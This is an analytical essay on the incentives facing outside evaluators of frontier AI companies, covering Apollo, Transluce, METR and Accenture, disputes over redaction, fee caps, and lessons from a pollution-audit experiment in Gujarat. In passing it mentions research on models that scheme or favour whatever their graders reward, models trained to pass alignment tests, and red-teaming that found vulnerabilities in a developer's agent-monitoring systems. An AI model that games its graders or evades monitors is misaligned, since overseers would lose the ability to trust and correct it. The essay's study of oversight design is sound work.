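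As an invented example, suppose the access in the announcement was worth 100 to Apollo, and the same six people could have produced work worth 60 elsewhere. Before signing, Apollo would have turned down any offer worth less than 60. After it has prepared tests for OpenAI's systems and turned other work away, those six people's work elsewhere may be worth only 20. OpenAI could then reduce the access until it was worth only 21, and Apollo would still do better to stay.

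This is hold-up whether or not anyone at OpenAI planned it. A security team that refuses a series of requests, each for a sensible reason, can constrain the assessor as much as an executive who is trying to limit the findings.

Apollo can also put pressure on OpenAI by threatening to resign. OpenAI opposes government-led oversight because it says the government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and it offers its work with outside organisations as a better way to keep the industry safe. An assessor resigning in protest would seriously damage that argument. The Accord's 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor makes the timing even more awkward. In complaining about outside pressure, Chen was in effect accusing Apollo of exploiting OpenAI's need for the programme.

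Apollo's threat to leave is probably weaker than OpenAI's threat to withdraw access. If Apollo left, OpenAI would still have METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and could say that most of its assessors were satisfied. Apollo has no comparable replacement for OpenAI. Much of its published research has come from joint work with the company, including tests of training meant to prevent scheming and a study of how models come to favour whatever their graders reward. If Apollo lost access, it would lose the material for such studies as well as the pilot.

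Meinke spoke up anyway, which would not be expected of an auditor who cared only about money and access. Apollo may value its reputation for rigour more than the pilot, or the narrowed access may have become worth so little that Apollo had little to lose. The second explanation would be less encouraging, because it implies that a developer who offered somewhat more could have kept Apollo quiet. The other signatories of the Accord are also looking for auditors, and whether any of them hires Apollo will give a first hint of how developers treat an assessor that complains.

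### The offer for Goodfire

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by Mowshowitz. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

OpenAI may have wanted only Goodfire's tools and researchers. But the chance of being bought by a client makes a good relationship with that client more valuable to an assessor, even if the client pays no fee. If there were a 1% chance that OpenAI would one day pay $1 billion more for Goodfire than it is otherwise worth, that chance would be worth $10 million to Goodfire's owners, and a harsh public report could eliminate it.

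Goodfire's refusal is evidence that its owners don't simply take the highest offer, but they could accept a similar one later. METR and Transluce are non-profits with no shareholders to profit from a sale. A rule against buying an assessor for some years after an assessment would address the problem directly, as cooling-off periods do for job offers to individuals.

### Disclosure of refused access

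Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research is allowed to explain the limits on its work, including redactions and refused attestations, and describes these "meta-transparency" rights as an essential part of the pilot. They are meant to discourage developers from refusing reasonable requests, because the public would learn of the refusal. Disclosure costs almost nothing, requires no new law and reveals no trade secret, since a report can say that OpenAI withheld a set of logs without describing their contents.

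The model of an auditor's choice between reporting a fault and keeping quiet shows how far disclosure could help. Transluce has no fee from OpenAI at stake, so by reporting a fault it risks only the value of future access. Suppose reporting carries a 50% chance of losing that access, and silence has a 10% chance of coming to light. Reporting is then the better choice only if Transluce's donors would respond to a discovered silence by withdrawing support worth at least five times the access. If fear of bad publicity reduces the chance of retaliation to 10%, support worth as much as the access is enough. Disclosure therefore reduces how much support donors must be ready to withdraw, but they must still be ready to withdraw some.

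A duty to disclose refusals works better than an option to disclose them, because an assessor with the option has to decide each time whether to annoy the developer, as it does with an adverse finding. Transluce has committed in advance to publishing the full list of refusals, so OpenAI can't reasonably treat an entry as hostile, and Transluce can't quietly drop one to protect the relationship without breaking its word. Apollo's right to explain refused attestations leaves it more discretion and therefore exposes it to more pressure.

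A developer's refusal to show records is stronger evidence of a problem when companies rarely refuse for innocent reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a set of records reveals a serious problem, and that a developer with something to hide always refuses to show them. If developers with nothing to hide also refuse 40% of the time, for reasons of security or convenience, a refusal raises the chance of a serious problem only to 38%, which a developer can easily tolerate. If they refuse just 5% of the time, the chance rises to 83%, which would be very uncomfortable for the developer.

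A list of what every assessor should normally receive would bring the refusals that need explaining closer to the second case. This partly supports OpenAI's main reply to its critics, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Transluce will document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by a group of evaluators, but developers have not agreed on how much access is normal, so OpenAI can present almost any refusal as ordinary caution. But Altman set a standard of a kind in September, and comparing an assessor's access with an employee's is a fair way to hold the company to it.

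A list of refusals would not show every way a developer can withhold access. Assessors can request only what they know about, and they will know about less if they can't read the company's messages. A developer can also end an assessor's access without refusing a request, by not inviting it back. Transluce has reduced this risk by announcing that it and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, so people will notice if it doesn't happen. But the details are not final, and the pilot ends around mid-January. Transluce may therefore be writing about OpenAI's tests while negotiating with OpenAI for the access it wants next.

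Listing refused access requests in a final report helps readers judge how far to trust the conclusions, but by then the access can no longer help the assessment. Meinke complained while OpenAI could still change its mind, and two senior executives answered publicly, which is more of a response than most adverse findings get. If Apollo now got the access, that would be a better sign of bargaining power.

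OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and share what it learns. Starting small is a sensible way to build trust with outsiders who will handle sensitive material. But it also means that the most valuable access always comes later, and OpenAI will decide who gets it after reading what each assessor wrote about the last round.

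## Anthropic and its two evaluators, METR and Accenture

Anthropic made much the same pledge as OpenAI in September 2026 and chose two evaluators, METR and Accenture, to help fulfil it. METR is a non-profit with a few dozen staff and takes no money from developers. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy with revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. If they displeased Anthropic, METR could lose its access and Accenture could lose a wider business built on Anthropic's products, yet both would count as independent under a rule based only on fees.

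Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally, which is a stricter test than one based on fees. The second condition is hard for METR and Accenture to meet, because METR can't do this work without Anthropic's models and records, and tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to write software with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

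### The terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. They have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. By contrast, Apollo Research's staff at OpenAI may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved.

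The fullest account of the publication terms is a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Its examples were customer data, legally privileged communications, and information about its models' architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

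Fixed categories for redactions prevent Anthropic from inventing a new reason for secrecy after reading an unfavorable draft. However, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within a category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If the two disagree, METR can complain publicly but can't restore the text. An outside lawyer bound by confidentiality could settle such disputes without exposing secrets.

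Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. A bank can't remove its examiners, but no law stops Anthropic from ending or narrowing METR's access. Doing so would hurt Anthropic, because Amodei promised "ongoing" access in a widely read essay and METR would presumably make the change public. But Anthropic would still have Accenture, which might be enough to satisfy the White House Accord.

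### What METR takes from developers

Most of METR's income comes from donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so no developer could pressure it by threatening to withhold a fee.

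METR does accept free tokens, the units of text in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. Some of this is unavoidable, since METR has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd for METR to pay Anthropic to do so. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, where it would otherwise have to buy them. A developer could provide fewer tokens for this work without limiting the access an assessment needs.

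Donors also give METR a reason to be honest. The assumptions used earlier for Transluce were a 50% chance that an evaluator loses its access if it reports a fault and a 10% chance that it is caught if it hides one. Under those assumptions, if every donor behind the $71 million would leave after METR was caught hiding a fault, METR would do better to report one unless its access to the developer was worth more than $14.2 million. In practice, donors might not all leave, and some might lose interest in METR if it honestly reported a fault and lost its access.

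### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

Four days after Amodei published his essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. The most serious objection was that accounting rules would bar an auditor with social ties like METR's. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

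Another objection was METR's size. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges thought only a tiny fraction of them worked directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands of people. The six staff METR later sent can watch only a small part of what such a company does, however honest they are. In DeAngelo's terms, a shortage of staff makes METR less likely to discover a fault, while friendship and revocable access make it less likely to report one.

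Gyges also traced METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its own money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under an earlier name, Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR was spun off. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that METR would get the money, but admitted having no proof.

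This seems the weakest of the objections. Even if the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it was only about 14% of the total, and Anthropic's management would have to put pressure on METR through several other organisations. Still, METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not apply to people who own shares in developers. An investor stands to lose more from a damaging report than most employees do, so the ban would make more sense if it covered both.

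Curi reported that other critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophe from AI. Such ties could make an evaluator too alarmed, whereas Gyges fears that METR will be too indulgent. The same person could be both, believing that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic is the company most likely to handle it well.

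Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would be a cheap way to check METR's disclosures, and METR can afford it. It wouldn't answer the last objection, that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". To address that, Gyges thought Anthropic should have given a real auditor legally enforceable oversight powers.

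### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In May it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

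Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. This is evidence that the chance of losing a client by criticising it (p) may be well below the 50% assumed in the model of an auditor's choice, at least for METR and Anthropic. But a poorly argued report is a mild embarrassment that a company can fix in the next edition. We can't infer from METR's May review how Anthropic would treat an evaluator whose finding threatened to delay a product.

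On 5 November, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can make them safe. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two times.

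METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement that the acceleration was below 2 was accurate for that indicator, but readers would hardly have guessed how close the number was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Finding this discrepancy required access to both versions, which illustrates what an inside evaluator can add.

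The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold by then. This is a serious criticism because a threshold is of little use if a company can cross it without saying so.

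These findings make it hard to argue that METR never contradicts Anthropic, but they don't rule out milder leniency. Amodei had already named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern in September, so reporting that it was happening was consistent with Anthropic's public position. The word "plausible" is also cautious, though it may be accurate, since METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers can't judge whether it is, because Anthropic removed most of that evidence.

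### The November redactions

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

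Anthropic used a broader redaction right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, on 15 October. For both November documents, it could redact any non-public information, not only the narrow categories in the October terms. METR may have agreed to those assessments separately or earlier. The October announcement therefore does not reliably indicate what readers got in November, and readers will need a report published under the October terms to judge whether the narrow categories make a difference.

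Anthropic's formal rights also turned out to be a poor guide to how much it would remove. METR produced *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, leaving the conclusions unchanged. But that review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report. When METR saw more, it had more to report that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Deeper access can therefore make a report better informed while leaving less of its evidence public.

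Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, had warned about this in September in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science of losing control of AI is so young. Companies don't make standard claims that an evaluator can clearly confirm or refute. They report results on alignment tests, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that outsiders need to see the evidence, since nobody can develop safety standards from expert judgments they can't inspect.

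Redaction therefore makes Gyges's objections more important. If METR could publish all its evidence, other researchers could check its reasoning, and its staff's friendships wouldn't matter much. When the evidence is secret, the public has to trust METR's judgment and independence. Other researchers can seldom repeat the work either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights.

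Anthropic had reasonable grounds for the redactions. Details of how it speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, and the public would not benefit from a faster race. A second evaluator or a government institute could read the unredacted version and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. This review would reveal nothing to competitors and would make METR more likely to be caught if it ever softened a finding.

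### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) appeared on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that many details remained open and that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

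Anthropic pays for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither yet existed. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support and fund embedded evaluators. The admission is welcome, but Anthropic still pays in the meantime. It could reduce the problem now by signing a multi-year contract that it can't cancel or cut because of a bad report.

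If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue. Losing that income would have little effect on the company. Its staff can also apply much of what they learn to other developers' models, and the six signatories of the Accord all need an auditor. Accenture is thus less exposed to hold-up than Apollo Research, which committed a large part of its staff to one company.

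The rest of the relationship is larger and more awkward. In December 2025 the two companies launched the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with training for around 30,000 Accenture professionals. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Anthropic announced that the companies had also agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design new AI products. They have since launched one called Cyber.AI, which Accenture describes as a security platform that gives organisations "a defensive advantage".

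Accenture therefore earns money by persuading banks, hospitals and governments to rely on Claude, while another part of the firm examines whether Claude is safe. A report of a serious fault would embarrass the consultants who had recommended Claude. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited partnership deals that it had advised Enron on.

Accenture has some independence from Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture but also sells to it, and would hurt itself by driving away such a large customer. Accenture could also turn to OpenAI. Eight days before the Anthropic partnership, it announced a similar one with OpenAI and named OpenAI as one of its primary AI partners, according to TechInformed. Anthropic and Accenture also compete. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a services business with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion, which Fortune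 (2026) described as a direct rival to the big consulting firms. As a competitor, Accenture might welcome finding faults in Claude, but it also sells Claude.

A rough calculation suggests how much the wider business could matter. It again assumes that a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the client and that a concealed fault has a 10% chance of coming to light. It also assumes that all of Accenture's revenue is equally profitable. If only the $200 million fee is at stake, reporting a fault has an expected cost of $100 million a year, and Accenture would do better to report it if exposure of a cover-up would drive away more than about 1.4% of its other business. If $1 billion a year of work connected with Claude (an invented figure) were also at stake, the expected cost would rise to $600 million and the threshold to almost 9%.

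Andersen's lawyer said that Andersen lost 5% of its clients between the Enron scandal and the indictment. A loss on that scale would be enough to keep Accenture honest if it risked only its fee, but not if it also risked the Claude business. The comparison is loose because Accenture's clients, who buy software projects and outsourcing, might care less about a discredited safety report than audit clients did. But Anthropic would probably hesitate to end the wider partnership over one report. If the chance of Anthropic ending it were 10% instead of 50%, a loss of about 3% would be enough to keep Accenture honest.

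The calculation also treats Accenture as one decision-maker. Faculty is much smaller than its parent, and $200 million a year could be a large part of its income. Faculty's managers might depend on Anthropic as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron, even if the fee matters little to Accenture's shareholders.

### Caps on fee share

Accountants have long tried to limit how much an audit firm depends on any one client. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants, on which many countries base their own rules, sets limits for clients of public interest, such as listed companies and banks. If one of these clients supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's directors and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before issuing its opinion. After five such years in a row, the firm must resign unless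 a regulator or professional body agrees that the public interest requires it to stay. For other audit clients, the threshold is 30% over five years, and crossing it leads to a review.

European Union law also sets a 15% threshold for clients of public interest, but the client's share must exceed it for three consecutive years. The auditor must then discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee, which considers whether another auditor should review the work. If the share stays above 15%, the committee may keep the auditor for at most two more years. These rules, often called caps, therefore let a new audit firm exceed 15% for several years before it has to give up the client. This would help in a young field like AI auditing, where most specialists will start with one or two clients.

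To keep each client below 15% of its fees in the long run, an auditor that works only for frontier developers needs at least seven of them. Six equal clients would each supply 16.7%, and seven would each supply 14.3%. Only six companies signed the Accord, and they include a chip maker. In practice, clients are never equal. If one pays twice as much as each of the others, the auditor needs 12 others to bring it under 15%.

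The auditor could instead find work outside frontier AI. If one developer paid it $10 million a year, it would need at least $56.7 million from other clients. A consultancy can do this easily. A specialist firm of 20 people would have to grow much larger and do mostly other work, and it might lose the concentrated expertise that made it worth hiring.

Brundage and colleagues recognised the difficulty when they suggested that frontier AI might need a higher limit on fees than accounting uses. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Three of the paper's many co-authors worked at METR, which would comply with any limit on fees.

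A cap on fees can't do much by itself in a market this small. A higher cap would let more specialists in, but it would also permit the dependence that caps are meant to prevent. At 25%, an auditor could have just four equal clients. The accounting rules would be satisfied with seven, but that is still fewer than the 11 required in the model of an auditor's choice.

### What a fee cap overlooks

A cap would also give the wrong result for the evaluators Anthropic has chosen. The table adds a hypothetical specialist that has six equal clients, receives no free tokens for its own research and does no other business with any of them.

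| Auditor | Share of fees from Anthropic | Under 15%? | Dependence that the cap ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Yes | Access to models, records and staff; free tokens |
| Accenture | At most about 0.3% | Yes | Joint products; services built on Claude |
| Imaginary specialist | 16.7% | No | Access to models, records and staff |

Only the specialist fails, though it may have less to lose from offending Anthropic than Accenture does. It could diversify enough to pass by selling consulting services to banks, but it would not obviously be more independent if those services used Claude.

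Accounting also has rules about business relationships like Accenture's with Anthropic. The international code generally forbids an audit firm from having a close business relationship with a client, for example by combining their products and marketing the package under both names, unless the relationship is insignificant to both sides. Cyber.AI looks much like the kind of relationship the code forbids. The code usually allows a firm to buy a client's products on normal commercial terms, so it might allow Accenture's own use of Claude Code, though the scale of that use could raise doubts. These rules don't bind Accenture here, because it isn't auditing Anthropic's accounts.

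European law also caps the other services an auditor can sell to a public-interest entity it audits, at 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. If that average were $200 million, Accenture could sell Anthropic up to $140 million of permitted services a year. The cap would miss most of the problem, because Accenture makes its money from Claude by selling to other companies. A rule for AI auditors would need to count revenue from those sales as well as revenue from the developer itself.

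No accounting rule puts a value on access, because the law already entitles a company's auditor to see its books. An evaluator of frontier AI has no such right, and regulators would struggle to measure how much METR's future depends on seeing Anthropic's next model. They could at least count free tokens as income, valued at the price other customers pay. If METR raised $40 million a year from donors and received tokens worth $8 million from one developer (both figures are invented), the tokens would make up almost 17% of its income. That would put METR over the limit even if it had never taken a fee.

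## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and the case for pooled payment

A fee cap limits how much one client can pay an auditor, but the client still chooses the auditor and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a stronger measure in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had long hired the firms that measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In their two-year experiment, outsiders chose the auditors, a common fund paid them, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

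Brundage and colleagues cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few tests of an alternative to payment by the client. In every other audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the later study had to hire a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

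The court had foreseen some of the dangers. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and each of its teams could take on no more than 15 plants a year. The Board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. It could also close a plant that filed no audit, or cut off its water and electricity.

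Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800) to carry out, but plants paid 24,000 on average, and some audits reportedly sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

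Having many clients did not keep these auditors honest. In the simplest version of the auditor's choice model, honesty is more profitable once an auditor has more than 11 equal clients, and a single team in Gujarat could have 15. But a plant that heard an auditor was inventing figures had a reason to hire it. DeAngelo's argument holds only if clients want a believable report, and these plants mostly needed a form to file. A frontier developer that wants to convince cautious customers differs from these plants, but one that only wants to satisfy the White House Accord may not.

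### The experiment

The researchers worked with the Board and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
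- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and usually leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not when.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

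Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with plants' emissions in both groups.

### What the auditors reported and the plants emitted

The clearest sign that auditors made up readings under the old system was in their figures for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading is compliant without looking suspiciously good. The backchecks found only 19% of plants in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did.

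Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or roughly four-fifths, but did not end the practice. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit for particulate matter, while the backchecks found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings from assigned plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the change. This is encouraging for a field with few auditors, because it suggests that existing auditors can become more honest when someone other than the company they audit hires them.

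The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also influence the estimate. Capping their readings shrinks it by a third to a half, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

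The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This is probably because of how the Board enforced the limits. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power or water made up over 70% of its responses when inspectors found pollution of more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from accurate reports than plants only slightly over the limit did.

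### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Every plant in the new system received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. For instance, if a central fund pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants can keep looking for lenient ones.

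The timing gives some evidence about the effect of accuracy pay. At plants under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, presumably because the plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but not at the other plants. However, the researchers also showed the auditors how the formula would have scored their first-year readings, so some may have become more careful simply because they knew their readings were being scored.

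Backchecks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors with a recently backchecked client became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the plants still chose and paid them, perhaps because they realised that any plant could be checked.

Raising the fee probably achieved little by itself. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but the travel, sampling and laboratory work that auditors had often skipped cost about 26,000. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures.

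### How each part changes the auditor's choice

Assignment removes the client's power to dismiss the auditor, and a lenient reputation no longer attracts work. In the model, reporting therefore no longer costs the auditor the client's fees or business from other clients who dislike strictness.

Assigning auditors to clients also weakens the penalty for concealing faults, because an auditor's other clients can't leave if it proves dishonest. Whoever assigns the work therefore has to stop using auditors who conceal faults. In Gujarat, auditors had reason to fear that the Board would strike them off or leave them out of the second year.

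Under pooled payment, the client no longer pays its auditor directly, which helps mainly when someone else also chooses the auditor. Setting the fee in advance also protects the client, since an assigned auditor might otherwise demand more money for a good report.

Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has an 89% chance of being checked at least once. Paying for accuracy then penalizes inaccurate work as a small legal liability would, but without a lawsuit. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate, or 39% of the average fee.

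Together, these measures could be enough to get a frontier AI auditor to report problems if it has four equal clients whose access is worth as much as their fees. Under assignment, reporting a client risks only access, an expected loss of 0.5, where 1 is the value of one client's future fees. If the assigning body drops every auditor it catches keeping quiet, an exposed auditor loses all four clients' fees. The expected loss from silence is then 0.4 at a 10% chance of exposure, so the auditor still does better to keep quiet, and 0.8 at a 20% chance, so it does better to report. But if the body has few replacements and drops only half of the auditors it catches, the expected loss at 20% falls to 0.4.

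### A pooled fund for AI assessments

Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture, as Stanciuc reported. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, had already described how a pool might work. The leading developers would each contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%, which was about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. Philanthropists could add to the pool.

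The fund would select and pay the assessors, set minimum qualifications and approve evaluation methods. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to move to another developer after a set period, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate, though a voluntary fund would have few to use.

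The sums look adequate, since five developers would contribute between $50 million and $250 million and METR, by comparison, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, because a developer that rents its computers has lower capital spending than one that builds data centres, even if its models are just as dangerous.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a regulator that administers a common pool. They think even a small industry levy could pay for a much larger field of auditors. But they found too little evidence to recommend any one payment model and asked for progress by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, Anthropic still pays Accenture directly.

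### Who would control the fund

The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool themselves, so no plant could threaten to stop contributing, as a developer could with an AI fund. Had the 473 plants paid equal shares, each would have supplied about 0.2% of the total. Five developers paying equal shares would supply 20% each. If they instead paid in proportion to their spending, and one spent $100 billion and the other four $19 billion each, the largest would supply 57% of the fund and could cripple it by leaving. The fund would then depend on its largest contributor, as an auditor without pooling depends on a large client.

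Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. But developers control the Forum. Their membership fees pay for it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*, and their representatives make up its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of whom work in policy or public affairs.

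The AI Safety Fund shows how easily a fund can lose its independent administrator and end up managed by a body that developers run, even if nobody plans it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists gave it more than $10 million in total, and the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the developer-run Frontier Model Forum took over, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

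That fund already supports some of the organisations that evaluate its contributors' models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, which now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic. The grants pay for research, not audits, and there is no sign that the Forum has used them to influence a report. But an evaluator hoping for another grant has a reason to stay on good terms with all the Forum's members.

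A fund that developers control could therefore be worse than direct payment. An auditor with four clients that each pay it the same fee risks one fee when it reports a fault, but it risks all four if its income comes entirely from the fund. If the one client has a 50% chance of dismissing the auditor, the expected loss under direct payment is half a fee, so the fund is worse if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of dropping the auditor for being strict.

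Gujarat's later reform suggests one way to reduce this danger. In 2015 the state extended random assignment to its whole audit scheme. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a particular plant, and plants pay a fixed charge. Academic auditors recheck some of the work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. Random assignment would similarly limit the power of an AI fund's board over individual audits. The board could still exclude a strict auditor from the list of eligible firms, so developers shouldn't vote on that list either. A levy set by law would stop developers from threatening to leave the fund.

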